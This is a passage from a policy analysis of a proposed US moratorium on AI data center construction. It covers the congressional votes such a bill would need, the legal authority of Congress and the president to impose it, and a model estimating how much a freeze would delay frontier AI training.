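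Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on Pallone's committee, also opposed the moratorium, though she said she understood his position. She and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider a federal standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure that serves them. The measure is modest, because a state could consider the standard and reject it. The committee approved the act unanimously in July. Siegel reported that Democrats called it a good first step and that Republicans hoped it would show angry voters they were responding.

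The campaign's organizers oppose this approach. Two days after the midterms, more than 160 groups urged Congress to reject "permitting reform" and keep AI data centers off public lands (Gladstone, 2026, *160+ Groups to Congress*). On November 18, Food & Water Watch went further and called on Schumer to step down for promoting a permitting bill (Gladstone, 2026, *Schumer Must Step Down After Pushing Pro-Data Center Permitting Bill*). Its anger is understandable, since faster permits are close to the opposite of a freeze. But the moratorium's supporters would need the Senate's Democratic leader to bring their bill to a vote.

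Some Republicans share parts of Sanders's criticism of AI. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama wants companies to keep minors off chatbots and to face criminal liability when a chatbot encourages a young person to kill themselves, according to RSN's *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. Congress could impose these product rules without restricting data center construction.

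Josh Hawley has come closer by making his own call for a national freeze, but he does not appear to have endorsed the Sanders bill. The guarantee on rates he demands is much closer to Schumer's position than to Sanders's. Republicans who join a campaign on those terms could leave as soon as Congress deals with electric bills, which would address one of Food & Water Watch's complaints but would not slow AI.

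### What voters decided in November

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and data centers lost 40 of 41 local votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporters of a freeze often cite a larger figure, 46 out of 47, which some news reports have attributed to the midterms alone. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that this figure covers measures throughout 2026 up to November 13. Four more measures were scheduled for December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

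These were local votes on quite different questions. In Ohio, which had 21 of the November measures, the towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three others banned them outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Illinois had seven measures, and at least some of them were only advisory.

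Places that hold such votes usually have organized opposition to a project already, so the near-perfect record probably exaggerates how unpopular data centers are. Polls still find strong opposition. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of respondents opposed having AI data centers built near them. Some of those people might be happy to have the same buildings go up in another state. A temporary ban on new construction is closer to a moratorium, and 71 percent of Ohioans favored one in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

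Not all of the winning candidates ran on a moratorium. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called in July for a moratorium until the state legislature could meet (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats could read the result as a mandate for a moratorium or for making the industry pay more.

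### The votes a moratorium would need

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and collect cosponsors again. The new committee chairs should be more receptive to it. Pallone expects to lead Energy and Commerce, where he could schedule hearings and a committee vote. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor. In the Senate, Sanders expects to chair the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the moratorium bill went to the Commerce Committee, which he will not control.

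A chair also has to work with the party's leaders and members. Siegel noted that pursuing such a contentious policy without most of the party's support could be a problem for a committee leader. Ocasio-Cortez, her nine original cosponsors, Pallone, Pingree and the two members-elect are fourteen people. Others may well support the bill, but it needs 218 votes to be sure of a majority in the House.

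If every Democrat voted for a national moratorium, which is a generous assumption, the party would supply at least 54 votes in the Senate and about 255 in the House, according to seat counts in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Those counts are from the day after the election, so the final numbers may differ slightly.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
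|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | about 255 | none |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | at least 54 | up to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | about 255 | about 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | at least 54 | up to 13 |

The House figures assume that all 435 members vote. Democrats could pass the bill there even if 37 of their own members voted against it. In the Senate, they would still need about five more Republicans to end a filibuster if Hawley supported it.

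A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster, but Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 48 Republican votes across the two chambers. Unless many Republicans change their minds, a national freeze of this kind could not realistically become law before his term ends in January 2029, and even then it would need a president willing to sign it.

### What the bill can do without passing

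Pallone has indicated that he would use a moratorium bill as leverage, even though it is unlikely to pass. He told Siegel that if Congress could not agree on guardrails, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." Companies that fear a freeze have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise resist, and some had already begun to negotiate. Over the previous four months, Pallone's staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local communities.

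This threat is weak because the companies can also see that a federal moratorium lacks the votes, and they have little reason to fear one before 2029. But state governments can act sooner, and the sites the companies are planning will take years to build. A company might accept federal rules on electricity costs in 2027 to make a freeze less attractive to the next president, especially if those rules also gave it some protection from state bans.

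It is hard to tell whether the threat has achieved anything so far. The House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act a few weeks after Pallone called for a moratorium, but members were already working on similar energy legislation by then. Public anger over electric bills could explain both his call and the committee's approval.

A partial freeze may have better prospects than a full one. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. She could try to add a clause barring the department from spending money to approve data centers on the public land it manages. Congress has to fund the department every year, and Trump could not veto the clause without vetoing the whole spending bill. Senate Republicans could still block the clause, and companies could still build on private land, but Democrats could offer to drop it in exchange for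 something else they want.

Majorities can also investigate, and hearings could bring out the facts about water, power and secret land deals that the Energy Department would collect under the bill. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reported. A floor vote would make every House Democrat take a public position before the 2028 primaries, so party leaders might prefer to avoid one.

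### Sanders turns to superintelligence

Sanders has been putting more effort into a different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than humans. In August, Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honor past commitments and "Pause AI development", according to Common Dreams.

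On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". This had no legal effect, because only a president can formally declare one. No vote followed, and the superintelligence bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children, but his greatest concern was human survival. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans and saw "a real possibility that AI could escape human control". He conceded that experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

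Sanders has clearly shifted his emphasis from data center construction to AI models. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported that he plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in 2027, and mentioned the data center moratorium only as part of his record. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed proposals similar to the superintelligence ban. Sanders has not disowned the moratorium, and his method has changed more than his aim. He already meant the freeze to slow AI, and the newer bill tries to do so directly instead of by limiting data centers.

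Sanders still used data centers in the speech as evidence of what the public wants, calling the year's 46 local victories "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Those victories are better evidence for his first bill than for his second, because people in Piqua, for example, were voting on buildings in their own community. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, which is more relevant to the second bill, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

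The change of emphasis could leave the moratorium without an energetic champion in the Senate, where Sanders began with no cosponsors. It could also simplify the campaign, because McGovern and Pingree could argue for a freeze over water and electric bills without having to persuade colleagues that AI might cause human extinction. They would then have to explain why Congress should stop all construction instead of making data centers pay for their power and clean up their pollution, the approach most of their party already prefers.

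## Who has the legal power to impose a national moratorium

Congress could probably impose a national freeze on data center construction, but a president acting alone almost certainly could not. No court has ruled on a federal freeze of this kind, but settled cases about coal mines, sports betting and tariffs support both conclusions. The difference could become important after Trump leaves office, when supporters of a freeze might have a sympathetic president but too few Senate votes to pass a law.

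### The power over interstate commerce

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and these do not include a general power over land and buildings. States have that power and share it with local governments. *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes land use, permits and construction as largely state and local matters. To freeze construction nationwide, Congress would have to rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce "among the several States".

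The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause as covering the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move through them, and economic activities that substantially affect commerce between states. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel of commerce, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. Congress could argue that data centers are part of that channel, but no court has decided whether they are. A safer argument would be that building data centers substantially affects interstate commerce.

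Three Supreme Court cases mark the limits of Congress's power under the Commerce Clause. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun within 1,000 feet of a school, because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins and colleagues, 2023) places the case in a series of decisions since the 1990s in which judges have again enforced the boundary between federal and state power. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because the combined effect of all such growing could affect the national market. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), five justices concluded that Congress could not use the Commerce Clause to make people buy health insurance, because the clause lets Congress regulate commerce but not force people to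 take part in it.

A construction freeze should satisfy all three limits on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Building data centers is plainly economic activity, since companies spend tens of billions of dollars on a single campus and sell its services in every state. A 15-megawatt cluster might have little effect on the national economy by itself, but under Gonzales v. Raich Congress could consider the combined effect of all small clusters. A freeze also would not force anyone to buy or build anything.

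Opponents would probably argue that Congress was regulating land use, a local matter. Coal companies made nearly the same argument to the Supreme Court in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association, Inc.* (1981) and lost. They were challenging a 1977 law that required them, among other things, to restore steep slopes to roughly their original shape after mining. The Court required only that Congress have a rational basis for finding that surface mining affected interstate commerce, and that the rules be a reasonable way to deal with those effects. It found that the law met both conditions. Coal crossed state lines, and pollution from mining could too. Congress had also worried that states would weaken their standards to compete for mines, and the same concern applies to states competing for data centers.

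The mining law had a stronger factual record than the moratorium bill has. Congress passed it after six years of hearings and debate, and included findings on floods, landslides, polluted water and damage to commerce. The moratorium bill's Senate text relies mainly on warnings about AI from technology executives and researchers, and its findings do not mention interstate commerce. Courts do not require findings about interstate commerce, but such findings help judges see a connection to it that might not be obvious.

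The sponsors could easily add evidence that data centers have effects across state lines. In *Data Center Moratorium or Ban*, a brief for student debaters, Bauschard (2026) cites the independent monitor of PJM, a power market that serves all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's increase in the cost of reserving power supplies to data centers.

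Bauschard is more doubtful about federal power and calls the Commerce Clause argument contestable. In Davidson (2026), *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, analysts also described the extent of federal authority over data centers as untested, but they mainly expected disputes over whether federal or state regulators control electricity rates. A law that only banned construction would avoid most of those disputes.

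### Banning builders or commanding states

Congress would have to direct the ban at companies, because the Supreme Court does not allow it to order states to deny permits to data centers. The Court calls such orders commandeering. In New York v. United States (1992), it held that Congress could not make states either regulate radioactive waste or take ownership of it. In Printz v. United States (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers.

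Murphy v. NCAA (2018) is the closest precedent. Congress had barred most states from authorizing sports gambling, which New Jersey wanted to allow at casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues argued that telling states what not to do was different from making them carry out a federal program. The Court called that distinction "empty" and struck down the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains. Congress can override state law when it regulates private conduct, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures.

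The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill should pass this test because it would ban the construction itself. The federal ban would prevail even if Texas wanted a data center built. The ban could also cover a state university's computing center, since Congress may apply the same rule to public and private owners of the same kind of facility.

The environmental coalition and the AI Now Institute also want to stop approvals, but that demand would need redrafting because Congress does not control local governments. Congress could pause federal approvals, but it could not order a county in Ohio to stop issuing building permits or a town council to vote on a project. It could achieve much the same result by forbidding companies to build without the town's agreement.

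Under this rule, Congress also could not require state and local inspectors to report violations or shut down work, even though they visit building sites far more often than federal officials do. The Energy Department would need its own inspectors or voluntary help from state and local governments, and a state that wanted more data centers might refuse to help.

Congress could instead offer states money to adopt their own freezes. The conditions would have to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and states would need a real choice to refuse. Any state could decline the money and keep allowing construction, so this would not guarantee a national moratorium.

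### What the government might owe developers

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A law can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. A developer who won a takings claim against the United States would normally receive money and the moratorium would stay in force, so such claims are a greater risk to the federal budget than to the moratorium's legality.

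Judges usually apply the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), in which the city stopped a railroad company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh:

- how much money the owner loses;
- how far the law interferes with what the owner reasonably expected when investing;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically occupies the property or regulates many owners for the public's benefit.

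The railroad company lost, partly because it could keep running the station. Owners have lost even after much greater damage. In 1915, the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000.

Tahoe-Sierra (2002) applied these principles to a temporary freeze. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that they were automatically owed compensation because they could not build anything during the freeze. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, reasoning that a temporary ban does not eliminate all of a property's value because the owner can expect to use the land later. Owners could still seek compensation under Penn Central, and the Court suggested that a freeze of more than a year might deserve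 special skepticism.

If the bill halted the one-gigawatt, $44 billion campus halfway through construction, the developer would keep paying interest while any chips already delivered became outdated. It might not be allowed to install those chips in an existing American data center, and the bill's export controls would limit sales abroad. The developer could lose billions of dollars, which would strengthen its claim.

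A company's expectations would depend on when it invested. A company that obtained its permits and loans in 2024 had little reason to expect a national freeze. One that broke ground in late 2026 knew that a bill was before Congress and that, by Troutman's count, more than 100 localities had adopted moratoriums. The character of the freeze would favor the government, because it would apply to a whole industry and officials would not occupy anyone's land.

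The missing end date would help the developer in court. The owners at Lake Tahoe were waiting for an agency to finish a plan, while a developer under the bill would be waiting for Congress to meet its own long list of conditions. A court would probably still consider the freeze a delay after one year, but might consider it close to permanent after six. Even then, the developer could still sell the site or turn it into a warehouse.

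The government could cite a wartime case to defend a moratorium against takings claims. In October 1942, federal officials ordered most American gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could go to mines more useful for the war. The order lasted almost three years. In United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. Courts would be less sympathetic to a peacetime freeze than to a wartime measure, but the case shows how much loss a federal shutdown can impose without becoming a taking.

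Under these precedents, a speculator with an empty field would almost certainly lose. The owner of the half-built campus would have a reasonable claim that grew stronger each year, though it would probably fail if Congress lifted the freeze within a year or two. The owner could also sue sooner than the coal companies in Hodel, whose claims the Court called premature because they did not concern particular pieces of land. Once ordered to stop work, the owner could point to a specific site and would not have to request a waiver first, because the bill has none.

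Bauschard, citing Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, reports that local governments typically reduce this risk by keeping freezes short, applying them only to future projects, exempting pending applications and allowing exceptions for hardship. The federal bill does none of these. Exempting projects under way would prevent the strongest claims, but it would also weaken the freeze on compute by letting companies finish some of the largest sites.

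Developers have begun to bring such claims against local governments. *Machines Fight Back* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit seeking $100 million over a moratorium in Hill County, Texas. A ruling would give some indication of how judges apply Penn Central to data centers, but a county's powers under Texas law differ from those of Congress.

The law firm Vorys notes that developers may also challenge moratoriums as arbitrary or as unfairly singling out data centers. Such a challenge would probably fail against an act of Congress, because courts uphold economic laws that have any rational purpose. The bill's vague phrase "at scale" is a more serious weakness. Hodel allowed officials to stop dangerous mining without a prior hearing, but the mining law set specific criteria and gave companies a prompt hearing afterward. The moratorium bill provides no hearing for a small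 developer who believes the ban does not apply.

### Permits, public land and the grid

A president who opposed new data centers could make some of them harder to build, but there is currently no federal license that every data center needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that data centers need approval mostly from state and local authorities. Federal agencies control some of the land, pollution permits and power connections that particular projects need.

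Environmental review is the weakest of these tools. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions before taking them. A private data center on private land, with state permits and no federal money, usually involves no such action. Even when the law applies, it requires a study rather than a particular decision. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), the Supreme Court held that regulators reviewing a Utah railroad did not have to study the oil drilling and refining it might encourage. By the same reasoning, an agency reviewing a power line to a data center would not have to study how AI companies might use the computers.

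Air permits affect more projects, especially those with their own gas turbines. But states issue most of these permits under the Clean Air Act, and MultiState reports that states with independent air programs have kept their own review schedules regardless of federal action. A regulator can refuse a permit because a plant would pollute too much, but not because its customers might build dangerous AI. A developer could also respond to a refusal by switching to cleaner power.

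Enforcement depends on who is president. Bauschard describes an NAACP lawsuit over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center and, he says, had no permits. Under Trump, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, citing national security. A different administration could have supported the NAACP, but it would still have been enforcing limits on air pollution rather than on compute.

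Builders also need a federal permit to fill certain wetlands. Since Sackett v. EPA (2023), that requirement has covered only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to bodies of water such as rivers and lakes. Many developers can avoid needing the permit by choosing sites without such wetlands.

The federal government has the most control over its own land. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full authority over that land. Congress has delegated much of the daily management to agencies, so a president could have them stop offering sites for new data centers, as long as they followed land management laws and respected existing leases.

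Restricting grid connections would affect far more sites, but the federal government only partly controls them. Data centers have generally bought power from local utilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) explains. States regulate those retail sales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. In October 2025, Trump's energy secretary asked FERC to consider asserting authority over connections to the transmission grid for customers above 20 megawatts, mainly to speed them up. A later commission might use the same authority to slow connections down.

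Bauschard reports that the consumer group Public Citizen has urged FERC to allow a moratorium on new data center connections. The strongest argument for one would be a power shortage. PJM's latest auction for future supplies fell about 6,625 megawatts short of its reliability target, the first such shortfall in that market's history. FERC could probably defend a temporary pause in a region where new connections threatened blackouts. A nationwide pause would be harder to defend, because some regions have spare capacity and the law forbids undue discrimination between customers. FERC would struggle to justify connecting a steel mill but not an AI data center of the same size.

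If Congress passes new laws on data center power, Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects that courts will have to settle some disputes between FERC and the states, according to Davidson. Without a new law, FERC would be in a weaker legal position.

### Emergency powers and major questions

A president could declare AI a national emergency, but the declaration would only make available the emergency powers that Congress has written into other laws. It would not itself ban construction. The president also could not ban it by claiming a general power to protect the country. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

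The best-known emergency law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Trump used it to impose tariffs on almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled against him, holding that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The decision does not directly forbid a construction freeze, which is not a tax, but the law's other limits would make a freeze very difficult. The emergency must come mainly from outside the United States, and the president may act only on property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An American company's construction on American land would usually meet neither condition.

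The same law does let a president block imports, and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a president might try to stop data centers by blocking the chips. That would still require a foreign threat, and the danger Sanders describes comes mostly from American companies. Another trade law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, lets the president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. Either law would be a more plausible basis for limiting chip imports than for halting construction, but neither would affect chips made in the United States.

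Any attempt to base a construction freeze on an old law would also face the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court has used this reasoning to reject a plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt and a rule requiring vaccination or testing for 84 million workers.

The closest comparison is the COVID-19 eviction moratorium, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease. That law mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban in Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS (2021), citing its enormous cost and the fact that states normally regulate relations between landlords and tenants. States also normally regulate land use, and no existing law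 clearly lets the president stop private construction across the country.

In the tariff case, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The three liberal justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now appears "more tenuous". That is less true for domestic policy, because the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs and had all voted to block the student debt plan and the vaccine rule. If their views hold, six justices would probably apply the doctrine to a president's freeze on data centers.

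The doctrine would not threaten a moratorium enacted by Congress, because it reserves large decisions for Congress. A law stating that construction "may not commence or proceed" would be as clear as a court could require.

### Two federal pauses that reached court

Presidents have paused industry activities that already required federal permission. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar halted new deepwater drilling for six months. The order covered waters deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued.

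In Hornbeck v. Salazar, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the Interior Department's moratorium on deepwater drilling in June 2010. Federal law allowed the interior secretary to suspend drilling to prevent serious harm, and the judge did not dispute that power. But he found that the department had not explained why one disaster justified stopping every deepwater rig. He therefore concluded that the order was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the standard courts use to overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions.

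Salazar issued a second moratorium in July with a fuller explanation, and lifted it in October. Companies then complained that the department was not acting on their permits. In a related case in February 2011, the same judge ordered the department to decide on five applications within 30 days. An agency that left data center applications unanswered instead of declaring a formal freeze could face similar orders.

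In January 2024, President Joe Biden's administration paused new approvals of liquefied natural gas exports to countries without free trade agreements with the United States. It wanted time to update its studies of how these exports affect prices and the climate. Louisiana and 15 other states sued, and on July 1, 2024, a federal judge in Louisiana suspended the pause in Louisiana v. Biden. He found that the pause probably conflicted with the Natural Gas Act, which requires the Energy Department to approve exports unless they are against the public interest and to handle applications promptly. He also found that the department had not justified its change of policy. His order did not require the department to approve any particular project.

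These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, so they do not bind other courts. Both judges sat in Louisiana, whose economy depends heavily on oil and gas, and judges elsewhere might have been more lenient. But the requirements they applied, that an agency must follow its governing law and give good reasons, are settled law. An agency that froze all large data centers because some strain the grid would have to explain why the freeze also covered Stratos, the Utah project that plans to generate its own power. Congress would not have to explain this, because the "arbitrary and capricious" standard does not apply to its laws.

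Both pauses had a firmer legal basis than a data center freeze would have, because oil companies were drilling in federal waters and gas companies needed federal permission to export. Most data center developers need neither federal land nor a federal license to build. An executive pause is also easy to undo. Trump ended the gas export pause on his first day back in office, in January 2025, without asking Congress.

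## Whether a construction freeze would limit frontier training

If Congress froze construction, frontier training would be delayed, but by much less than the length of the freeze. Companies could keep training in the data centers they already run, and would get more out of them each year as their methods improved. On current estimates, a two-year freeze would set frontier training back by about a year. The delay could be anywhere from six to seventeen months, mainly because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. These figures assume that none of the blocked construction moves abroad. If some did, the delay would be shorter.

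### The one factor a freeze holds still

How capable a model developers can train depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For the whole country, it can be written as:

Effective training compute = installed stock × share used for training and research × algorithmic efficiency

The installed stock is the AI chips already running in powered data centers. The share is the part of that stock that frontier developers use to create models. The rest goes to inference and to other companies. Algorithmic efficiency is how much developers get out of each calculation, so it triples if a new method achieves the same result with a third of the calculations.

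A construction freeze would stop only the growth of installed data center capacity. Companies could still move chips from inference to training, and researchers could still look for better training methods.

Suppose the stock and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Without a freeze, effective compute grows ninefold in the first year. If Congress freezes the stock and companies respond by doubling the share they use for training, effective compute after one year is 6 times its starting level (1 × 2 × 3). Without the freeze, it would have reached that level after about ten months, so the delay is about two months. After two years, it is 18 times its starting level instead of 81, a delay of about eight months.

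A large shortfall in compute can therefore mean a fairly short delay. In this example, companies end the second year with less than a quarter of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, but that gap equals eight months of growth at the normal rate of ninefold a year.

The same calculation works for other growth rates. If a freeze lasts T years, the stock would have grown by a factor of S each year, algorithms improve by a factor of A each year, and companies multiply the training share by R once, then:

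Delay in years = (T × ln S − ln R) ÷ (ln S + ln A)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In the example, doubling the training share shortens the delay by about four months however long the freeze lasts, because companies can do it only once. Each year of the freeze adds six months to the delay.

### How fast the stock is growing

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the compute of about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million H100s' worth were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the United States has 72 percent of the compute installed worldwide since 2022.

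*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep to that pace, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. The most recent annual figure is 2.6-fold, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). Threefold annual growth is therefore a reasonable assumption, though perhaps slightly high for the next few years.

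The leading developers have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew even faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

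A freeze would not necessarily stop these two companies from growing, because they could rent capacity that others now use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has the compute of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. In the formula, such a deal raises the share used for frontier training if the previous user was doing something else with the chips.

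### Taking chips from customers

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI. To double its training share using only its own chips, it would have to shut down ChatGPT and every other product. Even a 50% increase, from half to three quarters, would halve its compute for customers. OpenAI also cannot reassign the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers, because OpenAI does not control them.

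During a construction freeze, frontier training could still grow by using existing chips that now serve other purposes. If the five largest developers use less than half of all AI compute, and devote about half of that to research and training, then less than a quarter of the total goes into making frontier models. That share could in principle quadruple, but only if every other user gave up its AI chips, including the companies that use them to recommend videos and advertisements, and none were left to run chatbots.

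Companies could move some chips to training by charging customers more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, measured by rough proxies, is growing about tenfold. It predicts a shortage in which people who need the best models pay more and everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that software developers were already complaining about usage limits and blocked third-party tools. A freeze would make the shortage much worse. A company could then raise prices, lose some users without losing revenue, and use the freed chips for training.

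But higher prices also make each inference chip more profitable, so a company would give up more money by moving it to training. OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to research in 2024 than in 2025, which suggests that companies tend to shift compute toward paying customers as their business grows. A company might still choose training if it feared a rival's next model, but pressure to make a profit might lead it to keep its chips on inference.

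More efficient inference would make the choice easier. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. With that gain, OpenAI could serve the same requests with a little over half as many chips and raise training's share of its compute from half to about 70 percent. However, some of the gain probably came from chips with better memory, which a freeze might prevent companies from installing. A 1.5-fold increase in the training share is more plausible than a doubling, but it is still a guess.

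### How fast algorithms are improving

Patel and Han (2026) ran the best controlled experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs and training methods for a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

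That figure could be too low for frontier developers, which also have unpublished methods. But it could also be too high. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and the largest models in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate.

Prices suggest much faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

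The 13-fold figure overstates algorithmic progress in training, since cheaper chips and stronger competition also lower prices. It also measures how quickly companies make an existing ability cheaper, which is easier than creating a new one. A developer can imitate proven methods or train a small model on a large model's answers. The highest estimate, from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, has the same limitation because it concerns the cost of matching earlier models' abilities. The paper also says that training compute has become a poorer measure of cost, because newer models do much more of their work while answering.

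### The delay on current estimates

It is reasonable to start by assuming that the stock grows threefold, algorithms improve 1.9-fold and the training share rises by half. Under these assumptions, a one-year freeze would delay frontier training by about five months and a two-year freeze by about twelve. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One-year freeze | Two-year freeze |
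|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 months | 12 months |
| The stock would have grown fourfold a year | 6 months | 14 months |
| Companies leave the training share unchanged | 8 months | 15 months |
| Companies quadruple the training share | none | 6 months |
| Algorithms improve 13-fold a year | 2 months | 6 months |

For a short freeze, the share of existing chips used for training matters most. If companies moved enough chips from other work to training, they could make up for a year of missing construction. A second year would be much harder to make up for because they would have few chips left to move.

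For a long freeze, the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the growth rate of the stock of chips, within the range of current estimates. If algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, each extra year of freeze delays training by another seven and a half months. At 13-fold a year, it adds less than four months. Faster algorithmic progress lets companies catch up sooner, although it does not replace the missing chips.

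### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

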